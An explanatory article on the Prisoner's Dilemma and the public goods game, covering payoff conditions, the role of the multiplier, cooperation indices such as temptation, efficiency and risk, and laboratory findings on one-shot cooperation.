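# Cooperation as a social dilemma: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the public goods game and the multiplier

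## The Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet everyone is better off if all cooperate than if nobody does. Economists and psychologists study such situations with two simple games that people play for money. The Prisoner's Dilemma has two players, who each choose to cooperate or to "defect" (not cooperate). The public goods game has a group of players, who each decide how much of their money to put into a common pool. In many laboratory versions, cooperating means giving money away, and the experimenter multiplies the gift by a factor, called the multiplier, before it reaches the others.

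The psychologist Robyn Dawes put the definition in this two-part form. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) gives the example of pollution alerts in Eugene, Oregon, when residents had to decide whether to drive or cycle. One car adds almost nothing to the smog, so each resident does better by driving, however many others drive. But if everyone drives, they are all worse off than if everyone had cycled. The definition compares each person's payoffs only with that person's other possible payoffs, so it doesn't require weighing a driver's convenience against a cyclist's discomfort.

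### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The name comes from a story about two men whom the police have caught with stolen goods and suspect of burglary. *Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the website of the mathematician Anatol Rapoport, gives the prison terms. If neither man confesses, each serves one year for possessing the goods. If both confess, each serves three years. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner serves five. The men are in separate cells, and each reasons the same way. If his partner confesses, he gets three years by confessing and five by keeping silent. If his partner keeps silent, he goes free by confessing and serves one year by keeping silent. So both confess and serve three years each, although they would have served only one year each if both had kept silent.

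The table below shows the general structure, using four letters for the payoffs. In each cell, your payoff comes first and the other player's second.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R, R | S, T |
| **You defect** | T, S | P, P |

R is the reward for mutual cooperation and P the punishment for mutual defection. T is the temptation, the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, and S is the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S.

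The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out the argument for defecting by taking the other player's two possible choices in turn. If the other player cooperates, you get R by cooperating and T by defecting, and T is larger. If the other player defects, you get S by cooperating and P by defecting, and P is larger. Defecting gives you a higher payoff in either case, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. You can reach this conclusion without guessing what the other player will do or knowing their payoffs. The other player can reason the same way, and if you both defect, you each get P. Since R > P, you would both get more if you both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone.

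Researchers usually add a second condition, 2R > T + S. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, credit it to Rapoport and his co-author Albert Chammah, and explain that it makes mutual cooperation the outcome with the largest combined earnings. The condition fails if, for example, T = 10, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. The first condition still holds and defection is dominant, but two cooperators earn 8 between them while a defector and a cooperator earn 10. If the pair play many rounds, taking turns to defect earns each of them an average of 5 a round, compared with 4 from steady cooperation. Even in a single round with no communication, two players who each cooperate with a probability of 0.8 can expect 4.2 apiece, slightly more than R. In such a game it is hard to say which choice is "cooperative", because a pair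 who want to maximise their combined earnings should not both cooperate. The second condition removes this ambiguity, but has the minor drawback of adding one person's money to another's, a comparison that Dawes's definition avoids.

### The transfer game

Many experimenters now present the Prisoner's Dilemma as a decision about giving. *Women are slightly more cooperative than men* (Capraro, 2018) describes the procedure in 31 online studies. The software pairs two strangers anonymously and shows them the same instructions. Each receives an endowment, e, and may send some or all of it to the other, who gets that amount multiplied by a factor k larger than 1. Across the studies, e ranged from $0.10 to $0.50 and k from 1.1 to 10. Some studies let people send only all or nothing, while others also allowed any amount in between. The analysis covered only people who had correctly answered four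 comprehension questions, including one about which choice would earn them the most money.

Take e = 10 and k = 2, with the all-or-nothing choice:

| | Partner transfers 10 | Partner keeps 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **You transfer 10** | 20, 20 | 0, 30 |
| **You keep 10** | 30, 0 | 10, 10 |

If both players transfer, each gives up 10 and receives 20. If both keep, each still has 10. If only one transfers, that player ends with nothing and the other has 30, the original 10 plus the doubled gift. These payoffs, T = 30, R = 20, P = 10 and S = 0, satisfy the first condition. They also satisfy the second, because the players have 40 in total if both transfer and 30 if only one does.

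When players can send part of the endowment, a player who sends x and whose partner sends y earns e − x + ky. The player controls only x, and each unit sent lowers the player's own earnings by one unit, whatever the partner sends. Sending nothing is therefore dominant, even though the partner's decision greatly affects what the player earns.

Biologists often write the same game in terms of a cost and a benefit (Capraro, 2019, *The dual-process approach to human sociality*). Cooperating means paying a cost c to give the other person a larger benefit b. Defecting means doing nothing. The payoffs are then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With c = 10 and b = 20, each payoff equals the one in the table above minus the endowment of 10.

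### The public goods game

In the transfer game a gift goes to one other person and none of it comes back. The public goods game changes both features. Each of n players starts with an endowment e and puts some amount into a pool, and every player then receives the same return from the pool, including those who put in nothing. In the linear version, which is the standard one, player i contributes c_i and earns

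e − c_i + m × (the sum of all contributions).

The constant m, called the marginal per capita return (MPCR), is the amount each group member, including the giver, receives from one unit in the pool. Experimenters often describe the same rule to participants as multiplying the pool by a factor r and dividing the result equally among the n members, so that m = r/n.

For example, four players play one round with e = 10 and m = 0.4, which corresponds to multiplying the pool by 1.6. Anna contributes 10, Ben and Carla contribute 5 each, and David contributes nothing. The pool holds 20, and each player receives 0.4 × 20 = 8 from it. Anna finishes with 8, Ben and Carla with 13 each, and David with 18. The contributions have raised the group's total from 40 to 52. But Anna, who contributed the most, has less than she started with, and David, the free rider, has the most. If Anna had kept her 10, each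 player would have received only 4 from the pool, and she would have finished with 14. Her contribution therefore left her 6 worse off and the other three 12 better off in total.

The cost is the same whatever the others do. The next table gives the payoffs when every player contributes either all or nothing.

| Other members who contribute 10 | Your payoff if you keep 10 | Your payoff if you contribute 10 |
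|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 14 | 8 |
| 2 | 18 | 12 |
| 3 | 22 | 16 |

In every row, keeping pays 6 more than contributing, so keeping is dominant, which is the first of Dawes's two properties. The second is that everyone does better if all contribute than if all keep. If all four keep, each gets 10 (top row), and if all four contribute, each gets 16 (bottom row).

Both properties depend on m lying between 1/n and 1. Contributing a unit costs a player 1 and returns m to them, so if m were above 1, a selfish player would contribute everything and there would be no dilemma. The group receives n × m from each unit. If m were below 1/n, or 0.25 for four players, contributions would reduce the group's total money and nobody would have a reason to want them.

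With two players, the public goods game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player contributes all or nothing, with e = 10 and m = 0.75. A player who keeps everything while the other contributes gets 10 + 7.5 = 17.5, and the lone contributor gets 7.5. If both contribute, each gets 15, and if neither does, each gets 10. In general, T = e + me, R = 2me, P = e and S = me. T exceeds R and P exceeds S because m is below 1, and R exceeds P because m is above one half. The second condition, 2R > T + S, also requires only that m exceed one half, so every two-person linear public goods game meets it.

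The game in larger groups is also closely related to the two-person game. Dawes reports a 1973 proof by Henry Hamburger that a group dilemma of this evenly spaced kind is equivalent to one in which each member plays the same Prisoner's Dilemma with every other member at once, making a single choice for all of them. In the four-player example, contributing 10 costs a player 6 and gives 4 to each of the other three. This is the same as playing three two-person games at once, each with a cost of 2 to the player and a benefit of 4 to the other person. If everyone contributes, each player gains 2 in each of the three games and, starting from the endowment of 10, ends with 16, as in the table.

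Experimenters have also used group games in which a player's contribution goes entirely to the other players. In the "give some" game, which Dawes adapted from research by Phillip Bonacich, each of five players either keeps $8 or has the experimenter pay $3 to each of the other four. Each player ends up with $12 if all give and $8 if all keep, while a single keeper among four givers gets $20.

### The first experiments

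Experimenters studied the Prisoner's Dilemma before it had its story about prisoners. In January 1950 Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, had the same two players play a game a hundred times for pennies. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, reproduces the payoffs. One player stood to earn more than the other, but each had a dominant choice, and both did worse if both made it than if neither did. If both had always made it, which was the equilibrium, the first player would have finished with nothing and the second with $0.50. If they had always cooperated, they would have earned $0.50 and $1.00. The pair whose play Flood reported in detail earned $0.40 and $0.65, well above the equilibrium but well short of full cooperation.

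Dresher and Flood took this as evidence that people do not generally play equilibrium strategies. Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, proposed a "split-the-difference principle" to supplement the theory. The report included a dissent from John Nash, whose equilibrium concept was being tested. Nash argued that a hundred rounds between the same two people are one large game in which each player can respond to the other's earlier choices, so the result did not test how people behave in the single game. He suggested rotating the players among different opponents and telling nobody what the others had chosen until the end. Flood and Dresher printed the comment but kept their own interpretation.

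Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician, added the story of the prisoners a few months later. He had come across the game on Dresher's blackboard and needed a way to explain it to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. His handout, "A Two-Person Dilemma", dates from May 1950 according to Rasmusen (2005), who traced it by writing to Tucker. It was not published until 1980, long after the story had given the game its name.

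Large-scale experiments followed in the 1960s. According to Kopelman's *Tit for Tat and Beyond*, Rapoport and Chammah ran theirs at the University of Michigan between 1962 and 1964. They published the results in the 1965 book *Prisoner's Dilemma*, which supplied both payoff conditions. Like Flood and Dresher, they had subjects play the game repeatedly, as did most later researchers. By 1980, Dawes guessed, psychologists had reported more than a thousand experiments on college students in repeated two-person games. He considered these experiments a poor guide to social dilemmas in general.

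### What "one-shot" means

Dawes's complaint was close to Nash's. When two people play repeatedly, each can reward the other's cooperation or punish the other's defection in the next round, so the choice that earns less now may earn more in total. A player who gives in the first round may therefore be generous or may be trying to earn more later. Capraro separates these cases using a distinction from the psychologist David Rand. Cooperation is "pure" when it cannot benefit the person who cooperates, as in a game with a single anonymous round, and "strategic" when it may benefit them, depending on what the other person does, as in a repeated game.

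Playing a game only once keeps participants' choices from affecting later rounds, and anonymity keeps those choices from affecting how others treat them after the experiment. The prospect of that treatment can strongly influence what they choose. In 1977 Dawes and two colleagues ran a dilemma in groups of eight with a good deal of money at stake, and participants became so upset that some asked to leave by the back door to avoid those who had double-crossed them. In one trial session the researchers made the choices public. The three defectors faced open hostility and stayed behind in the laboratory until the cooperators had gone. Someone who expects such hostility has a selfish reason to cooperate that isn't in the payoff table.

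Researchers use the term "one-shot" for more than one design. In a single-decision game, each participant makes only one choice in the experiment. In a one-shot game with rematching, each participant plays a series of rounds with a new partner every time. Rematching removes most of the reason to build goodwill with a partner, but participants can still learn from earlier rounds. As Gächter and colleagues point out, someone whose partner defected in an early round may be less willing to cooperate with the next one. Withholding all results until the end, as Nash proposed, prevents this but does not make the decisions independent. A participant who plays eight versions of the game in a row, with only the payoffs changing, may conclude that the experimenter expects a reaction to the payoffs and respond accordingly. Gächter and colleagues raised this concern about one of their own experiments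 and ran a second in which each participant saw a single game and made a single choice. Whether each participant saw one multiplier or several therefore matters for any claim about how people respond to a multiplier.

### Money and what players value

The numbers in all these tables are sums of money. The dominance argument shows which choice earns a player more, but it predicts what the player will do only if they care about nothing except their own earnings. Dawes insisted on distinguishing payoffs from what he called utilities, the values that govern a person's choice. Many people would not rob a bank even if they were certain to get away with it. Dawes thought few people would choose $500 for themselves and nothing for a friend over $498 for each.

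In the transfer game with e = 10 and k = 2, suppose a player values each unit of the partner's money at 0.6 of a unit of their own. If the partner transfers, transferring in return is worth 20 + 0.6 × 20 = 32 to this player, and keeping is worth 30, since the partner is left with nothing. If the partner keeps, transferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and keeping is worth 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 16. Transferring is better in both cases, so this player cooperates without any mistake in reasoning, even though the monetary payoffs still form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Dawes added that concern for others can have this effect only if people know what the others stand to gain.

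Gächter and colleagues observe that the relative size of the payoffs would make no difference to players who wanted only money for themselves. Such players would keep everything whether the multiplier was 1.1 or 10. But many people cooperate in anonymous one-shot games, so they evidently care about something besides their own earnings, and the size of the multiplier can matter to them.

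## What the multiplier does to the payoffs

In the transfer game, raising the multiplier makes a gift worth more to the partner without changing what it costs the giver. The all-or-nothing example with k = 2 extends to any multiplier: T = (k + 1)e, R = ke, P = e and S = 0. With e = 10, the payoffs are:

| k | T | R | P | S | T − R | P − S | R − P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
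| 3 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 90 |

The gain from defecting on a cooperator, T − R, is always e, and so is the loss from cooperating with a defector, P − S. Only the gain from mutual cooperation, R − P = (k − 1)e, grows with k. Both conditions for the Prisoner's Dilemma, T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S, hold exactly when k > 1.

A player therefore gains the same amount by defecting whether or not the partner cooperates. Hauert and McAvoy (2024) call this property "equal gains from switching" in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*. Many Prisoner's Dilemmas lack it. Ng, Au and Lai (2024) give an example in *The role of game riskiness on the expectation-cooperation link in social dilemmas*, with T = 35, R = 30, P = 25 and S = 5. Defecting there earns an extra 5 against a cooperator but an extra 20 against a defector, so a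 player who is confident that the partner will cooperate expects to lose little by cooperating. In the transfer game, such confidence doesn't change how much a player expects to lose by cooperating.

Each unit sent costs the giver 1 and brings the partner k, so the benefit-to-cost ratio, B, is k. Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014), in *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, gave each participant $0.10 and set k at 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10. When k was 10, a player could give a stranger a dollar by giving up ten cents.

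The ratio also determines how much a player must care about the partner for a transfer to be worthwhile. If a player values each unit of the partner's money at a fraction a of their own, sending one unit costs 1 and is worth a × k to them, so they gain if a is greater than 1/k. This threshold is one half when k = 2, one third when k = 3 and one tenth when k = 10.

### Temptation, efficiency and risk

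Researchers often describe a Prisoner's Dilemma by proportions rather than amounts of money. Gächter and colleagues use three such indices from Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), an analysis of 96 Prisoner's Dilemma studies. TEMPT is the fraction of T that a player would lose by cooperating with a cooperator instead of defecting. EFF, for efficiency, is the fraction of R that each player would lose if both defected instead of cooperating. RISK is the fraction of P that a player would lose by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting.

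An older measure, the K-index, comes from Rapoport's *A note on the "index of cooperation" for Prisoner's Dilemma* (1967). It is the gain from mutual cooperation, R − P, divided by the range of payoffs, T − S. (K is unrelated to the multiplier k.) The psychologist Richard Harris's indices of greed and fear divide T − R and P − S, respectively, by the same range. Some economists instead divide these two differences by R − P to get a "normalised gain" and a "normalised loss". The next table gives the formula for each index and its values in the transfer game.

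| Index | Definition | In the transfer game | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPT | (T − R)/T | 1/(k + 1) | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| EFF | (R − P)/R | (k − 1)/k | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| RISK | (P − S)/P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| K-index | (R − P)/(T − S) | (k − 1)/(k + 1) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Greed | (T − R)/(T − S) | 1/(k + 1) | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fear | (P − S)/(T − S) | 1/(k + 1) | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
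| Normalised gain | (T − R)/(R − P) | 1/(k − 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Normalised loss | (P − S)/(R − P) | 1/(k − 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

As k rises, TEMPT falls and EFF rises, so an experimenter who changes only k changes both. Suppose people cooperate more at k = 10 than at k = 2. They may care about the larger gain from mutual cooperation, or they may find defection less tempting when it adds 10 to a payoff of 100 rather than to a payoff of 20. The second explanation assumes that people think in proportions, because in money the temptation is 10 in both games. For someone who thinks in money, the multiplier changes only the gain from mutual cooperation. The experimenter doesn't know which way participants think, and so can't tell from this result alone why they cooperated more.

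To separate the two, an experimenter has to set each payoff individually. In one pair of games, Gächter and colleagues kept R, P and S fixed and raised T from 600 to 800, which raised TEMPT from 0.17 to 0.38 and left EFF and RISK unchanged. Changing k cannot raise T alone in the transfer game, because T always equals R + P.

Whether a larger multiplier makes cooperation less risky also depends on the index. RISK stays at 1 because a lone giver always loses the whole endowment. Fear and the normalised loss fall because they measure the same loss relative to larger payoffs. Ng and colleagues study another index, "game riskiness", which compares the spread of the two payoffs from cooperating, R − S, with the spread from defecting, T − P. In the transfer game both spreads equal ke, so by this measure the two choices are equally risky at every multiplier.

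The K-index combines all four payoffs in one number, and very different games can share a value. An example from Ng and colleagues with payoffs of 35, 30, 25 and 5 has a K-index of 0.17, as does a game with payoffs of 35, 15, 10 and 5. Fear is 0.67 and greed 0.17 in the first game, and these values are swapped in the second. The K-index, fear and greed always add up to 1, and fear equals greed in the transfer game, so the K-index determines both there.

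### Adding a constant to every payoff

Doubling every payoff leaves all eight indices unchanged. Changing the endowment e from 10 to 20 doubles all four payoffs, so e doesn't appear in any of the transfer-game formulas. Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't affect the differences between payoffs, so the K-index, greed, fear and the normalised gain and loss stay the same. But TEMPT, EFF and RISK all change, because each divides by a single payoff.

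This matters because most experiments pay a show-up fee. Capraro and colleagues paid $0.35, more than three times the endowment. At k = 2, the fee raises the game's payoffs from $0.30, $0.20, $0.10 and $0 to $0.65, $0.55, $0.45 and $0.35. TEMPT falls from 0.33 to 0.15, EFF from 0.50 to 0.18 and RISK from 1 to 0.22, while the K-index stays at 0.33. Leaving out the endowment and writing the game as a cost and a benefit, with P = 0, also changes the first three indices but not the K-index. EFF is then 1 at every multiplier, and RISK requires dividing by zero.

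Within one experiment this causes little trouble, since everyone gets the same fee and a larger k still means a lower TEMPT and a higher EFF. It is a problem when researchers compare experiments with different fees, and Gächter and colleagues suggest that such comparisons may need the normalised indices. It is unclear whether participants count the fee when they think about the game.

### The benefit-to-cost ratio in a group

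In the public goods game, a contributed unit costs the giver 1 − m after the return from the pool, and the other n − 1 players gain (n − 1)m between them. The benefit-to-cost ratio is therefore

B = (n − 1)m / (1 − m).

*Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993) describes an experiment in which four students receive $5 each and the experimenter doubles whatever they put in the pool. A contributed dollar returns $0.50 to the giver and $1.50 to the other three, so m = 0.5 and B = 1.50/0.50 = 3. The table shows other values for a group of four.

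| m | Pool multiplier r | Net cost of a unit to the giver | Total gain to the others | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 27 |

Doubling m from 0.4 to 0.8 multiplies B by six, because it doubles what the others gain and cuts the giver's cost to a third. Near the top of the range, small changes in m cause large changes in B.

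The multipliers in the two games are therefore not comparable. Tripling a transfer gives B = 3, but tripling a pool shared by four people gives B = 9. Multiplying that pool by 3.2 gives a higher B than multiplying a transfer by ten.

Ng and colleagues extend the indices for the two-person game to groups by letting R stand for the payoff when everyone cooperates, P for the payoff when nobody does, T for that of a lone defector and S for that of a lone cooperator. With four players and e = 10, raising m from 0.4 to 0.8 changes T, R, P and S from 22, 16, 10 and 4 to 34, 32, 10 and 8. TEMPT falls from 0.27 to 0.06, EFF rises from 0.38 to 0.69, and RISK, which is now 1 − m, falls from 0.6 to 0.2. In the transfer game the temptation stayed constant in money, but here it falls from 6 to 2, so changing m alters all the incentives, however participants think about them.

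The endowment has no effect on B, but it changes how much money is at stake. If everyone contributes everything instead of nothing, each player gains (nm − 1)e. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2023), in *No response to changes in marginal incentives in one-shot public good experiments*, gave each member of a four-person group 100 units and set m at 0.4 or 0.8. The gain from full cooperation was 60 units when m was 0.4 and 220 when it was 0.8. But the higher m also doubled each player's full-cooperation payoff, from 160 units to 320. To remove this difference, the researchers added a version with m = 0.8 and an endowment of 50, which brought the payoff back to 160. The gain from cooperating was then 110, still nearly twice the 60 at m = 0.4, and B remained 12 despite the smaller endowment.

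### The return to oneself and the return to others

Because m sets both the giver's cost and the others' benefit, people who give more when m rises could be responding to either. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, separated the two effects by paying the giver and the other members different amounts, an approach they credit to Carter and colleagues (1992). A token was worth 5 cents to a player who kept it. A contributed token earned the contributor an "internal return" of 2 or 4 cents and each other member an "external return" of 2 to 12 cents.

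Four of their combinations for groups of four are listed below, in cents per token.

| Internal return | External return | Net cost to the giver | Total gain to the others | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 12 |

When the two returns are equal, the game is the ordinary public goods game, with m = 0.4 in the top row and m = 0.8 in the bottom row. Moving from the top row to the second lowers the cost of giving but leaves the others' gain at 6 cents, so a player who responds to that change is responding to the cost alone. The two middle rows have the same ratio of the others' gain to the player's cost, but the player gives up 1 cent for the others to gain 6 in one row, and 3 cents for them to gain 18 in the other. Someone who cares only about the ratio would treat these rows alike, while someone who mainly dislikes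 losing money would give more when the cost is 1 cent.

### Where the dilemma ends

The public goods game is a social dilemma only if m lies between 1/n and 1. At the lower limit, the others gain what the giver loses, so B = 1 and a contribution only moves money from one person to others. With four players the lower limit is 0.25, and if m were 0.2, players who each put in 10 would get back only 8 each. When players have unequal endowments, m must be somewhat higher than 1/n for everyone to benefit from full cooperation, because the richest player puts in the most and gets back the same as everyone else.

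As m approaches 1, the cost of giving shrinks towards zero and B grows without limit. With m = 1.2, a player who puts in 10 gets back 12 from that contribution alone. Experimenters can therefore use values above 1 to check whether people who keep their money have understood the game.

In terms of the pool multiplier, the limits are r = 1 and r = n. (Some authors, including Hauert and McAvoy, use "marginal per capita return" for r rather than for r/n.) The transfer game has a lower limit of k = 1 but no upper limit, because none of the gift comes back to the giver. Even with a multiplier of 1,000, a selfish player would do better to keep the money.

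These limits apply when the multiplier stays the same however many people contribute. Hauert and McAvoy analyse games in which the multiplier changes with the number of contributors, which they think is more common in nature. Suppose four players with 10 each can contribute all or nothing, and the multiplier rises in equal steps from 1 for a single contributor to 3 when all four contribute. If the other three contribute, a player gets 30 by contributing and 27.5 by keeping the money. If nobody else contributes, the player gets 2.5 by contributing and 10 by keeping the money. Defection is no longer dominant, even though the multiplier never reaches n, because a selfish player who expects the other three to contribute will contribute too.

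### Larger groups

Adding people to a group can weaken or strengthen the case for giving, depending on whether the experimenter holds r or m constant. If the pool multiplier r is fixed, m falls as the group grows because more people share the same pool. With r = 1.6, m is 0.8 in a pair, 0.4 in a group of four and 0.2 in a group of eight. The group still gets 1.6 from every unit given, but less of it goes to the giver. B falls from 4 to 2 to 1.75, and approaches r in very large groups. If m is instead held at 0.4, B rises from 2 in a group of four to about 4.7 in a group of eight, because more people benefit while the giver's cost stays the same.

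*Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size* (Gächter and Marino Fages, 2023) compared groups of 3 and 30. In one comparison, m was 0.8 in the small groups and 0.08 in the large ones, so each contributed unit produced 2.4 in total in both. Full cooperation therefore raised each person's earnings by the same amount. But B was 8 in the small groups and only about 2.5 in the large ones, because members of large groups lost 0.92 on each unit they contributed, compared with 0.20 in small groups.

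Gächter and Marino Fages also describe m − 1/n, the distance between m and its lower limit. This measure comes from Weimann and colleagues (2019), who proposed that the benefit of cooperating is easier to notice when the distance is larger. The distance is about 0.47 in the groups of 3 and 0.047 in the groups of 30, although the gain from full cooperation is the same in both.

### What a selfish player would do

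A purely selfish player contributes nothing at any fixed multiplier within the limits. A higher m reduces the loss from contributing, but even at m = 0.95 the giver loses 0.05 on each unit. Ledyard contrasts the prediction of zero contributions with one from sociology and psychology, that altruism, social norms or identification with the group will lead everyone to contribute everything. In that simple form, the second prediction doesn't depend on the multiplier either.

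If people do give more when the multiplier is larger, something else must explain it. They may weigh the others' gain against their own cost, in which case a higher B should persuade more of them, or they may expect the others to give more and want to match them. Goeree and colleagues offer another explanation for the group game. They argue that random or mistaken choices should have a larger effect when the net cost of contributing is small, so a higher m, which lowers that cost, could raise contributions even among players who care only about themselves. That can't explain a response to k in the transfer game, where a mistaken gift costs the giver the same at every multiplier.

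## Prisoner's Dilemma experiments that vary the payoffs

More people cooperate when mutual cooperation pays more, even if they play only once with an anonymous stranger. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) found this among 348 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. T was $7, P was $2 and S was $1 in every session. R was $3, $4, $5 or $6 depending on the session, so each participant saw only one value. After choosing, participants guessed what percentage of people in the session had cooperated, and earned $3 if they came within five points.

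| R | People | Cooperated | Average guess | TEMPT | EFF | RISK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 81 | 23% | 32% | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| $4 | 98 | 34% | 43% | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $5 | 83 | 51% | 48% | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| $6 | 86 | 60% | 58% | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Each extra dollar in R raised the chance of cooperation by about 12 percentage points. The differences in cooperation between $3 and $4 and between $5 and $6 could each be due to chance, but the rise from 23% to 60% is far too large for that.

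It is less clear what people were responding to, because raising R changes temptation and efficiency together, as Gächter and colleagues note. Raising R from $3 to $6 reduces a player's gain from defecting on a cooperator from $4 to $1. It also increases what each player gains from mutual cooperation, compared with mutual defection, from $1 to $4.

The two games with the lowest R also fail the second Prisoner's Dilemma condition, 2R > T + S. When R is $3, two cooperators earn a total of $6, while a defector and a cooperator earn $8. When R is $4, both totals are $8. Someone who wanted to maximize the pair's total earnings therefore had a clear reason to prefer mutual cooperation only when R was $5 or $6. The largest step in the table, 17 points, is between $4 and $5, but each step has a sampling error of about 7 points, so this is weak evidence that the condition matters.

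Participants also expected others to cooperate more when R was higher. They made these guesses after choosing, and may have wanted to believe that others had chosen as they did. Charness and colleagues therefore asked 199 people who never played the game to guess the cooperation rates. Their average guess also rose with R, from 46% to 63%. Among players who made the same guess about others, cooperation was only 3 or 4 percentage points higher for each extra dollar of R, so much of the response to R accompanied a change in expectations.

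### Raising the multiplier

In the transfer game, a higher multiplier doesn't change how much money a player gains by defecting. Capraro and colleagues tested whether people respond to the multiplier anyway. They recruited 308 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for short paid tasks, and excluded anyone who misunderstood the payoffs. Each person made one decision, with the multiplier k set to 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10, and could send any number of their ten one-cent units.

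Across all the multipliers, 22.4% of people sent nothing, 19.2% sent half, 52.3% sent everything and 6.2% sent some other amount. As the multiplier k rose, fewer people sent nothing and more sent everything. The odds of sending everything increased by about 11% for each step of 1 in k, so they more than doubled between k = 2 and k = 10. The average transfer rose by about 0.24 units per step, or 1.9 of the ten units over the whole range. Capraro and colleagues considered this a small response to such a large change in k. They found no sign that the average transfer levelled off at high values of k, but they tested no values between 5 and 10.

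The shift from sending nothing to sending everything would be expected of people who value their partner's money at a fixed fraction of their own, since a transfer becomes worthwhile to them once k is high enough. Such people would have no reason to send half. The share of people who sent half showed no clear change with k.

Capraro and colleagues think these people were following simple rules of thumb. One rule is that an equal split is fair. Splitting equally doesn't ensure equal payoffs here, because the multiplier enlarges the gift and the partner is also making a decision. If k is 4 and a player sends 5 to a partner who sends nothing, the player ends with 5 and the partner with 30. Another rule is to guess that the partner will choose the middle of the scale, and match that.

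The participants' explanations give this reading some support. Among those who sent half, 24% said they wanted to be fair, 15% said they expected the partner to send half, and 22% said they were unsure what the partner would do. A further 16% described their choice as a compromise between generosity and self-interest, which isn't obviously a mistake about the payoffs. The rest gave no clear reason. These percentages come from only about 59 people. With so few, the experiment also can't distinguish a constant share sending half from one that declines as steeply as the share sending nothing.

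A single-decision experiment also cannot show how any one person would respond to a different k. Each participant might have their own threshold, sending nothing below it and everything above it. Or a higher k might make each person somewhat more likely to give. Both would produce the same gradual rise in the average.

### Separating temptation, efficiency and risk

A higher k lowers TEMPT and raises EFF, so the multiplier experiment leaves the same ambiguity as the one that varied R. Changing P creates a different ambiguity. In *When is the Risk of Cooperation Worth Taking*, Engel and Zhurakhovska (2016) had each participant choose in 11 games that differed only in P, without seeing any results between games. Cooperation fell as P rose. Gächter and colleagues point out that a higher P reduces the gain from mutual cooperation and increases what a cooperator loses against a defector. Either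 effect may have reduced cooperation.

Gächter and colleagues also describe a 2001 experiment in which Ahn, Ostrom and three co-authors kept efficiency constant. They fixed R and P and used a high and a low value for both T and S, making four games. Temptation affected cooperation more than risk did. However, participants played the games one after another against changing opponents and saw each result, which influenced their later choices.

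Mengel's analysis of 96 studies instead used the differences in payoffs between existing experiments. Among the 73 games that people played either once or with changing partners, RISK best explained the differences in cooperation, and TEMPT explained almost nothing once RISK and EFF were accounted for. In a post for the LSE Business Review, Mengel concluded that fear of being exploited, more than greed, usually stops people from cooperating. Mengel also recommended that policymakers try to reduce the risk of cooperating, for example through information campaigns or direct transfers, before trying to reduce temptation.

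Gächter and colleagues repeated the analysis after removing games that fail one or both of the Prisoner's Dilemma conditions. The table shows how much the cooperation rate changes when an index rises by 1 and the other two stay the same. A value of −0.26, for example, means a fall of 26 percentage points.

| Games included | Number of games | RISK | TEMPT | EFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73 | −0.26 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
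| Those with T > R > P > S | 66 | −0.14 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Those that also have 2R > T + S | 36 | −0.05 | −0.49 | 0.30 |
| Those with T > R > P > S but not 2R > T + S | 30 | −0.18 | −0.17 | 0.44 |

Removing just seven games nearly halves the estimate for RISK. In some of these games P equals S, so a player facing a defector earns the same by cooperating as by defecting. The television show *Golden Balls*, which Mengel uses as an example of low risk, has this structure. Two contestants each choose to split or steal a jackpot, and if one steals, the other gets nothing either way. Cooperation on the show is high, as Mengel's explanation predicts, but stealing has no advantage over splitting when the other contestant steals.

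The estimate for RISK falls close to zero in the 36 games that meet both conditions. Gächter and colleagues suggest a reason. When 2R is less than T + S, the pair earns most if exactly one of them cooperates. Raising S lowers RISK, but it also increases the pair's total earnings in that outcome, so people who care about the total may cooperate more.

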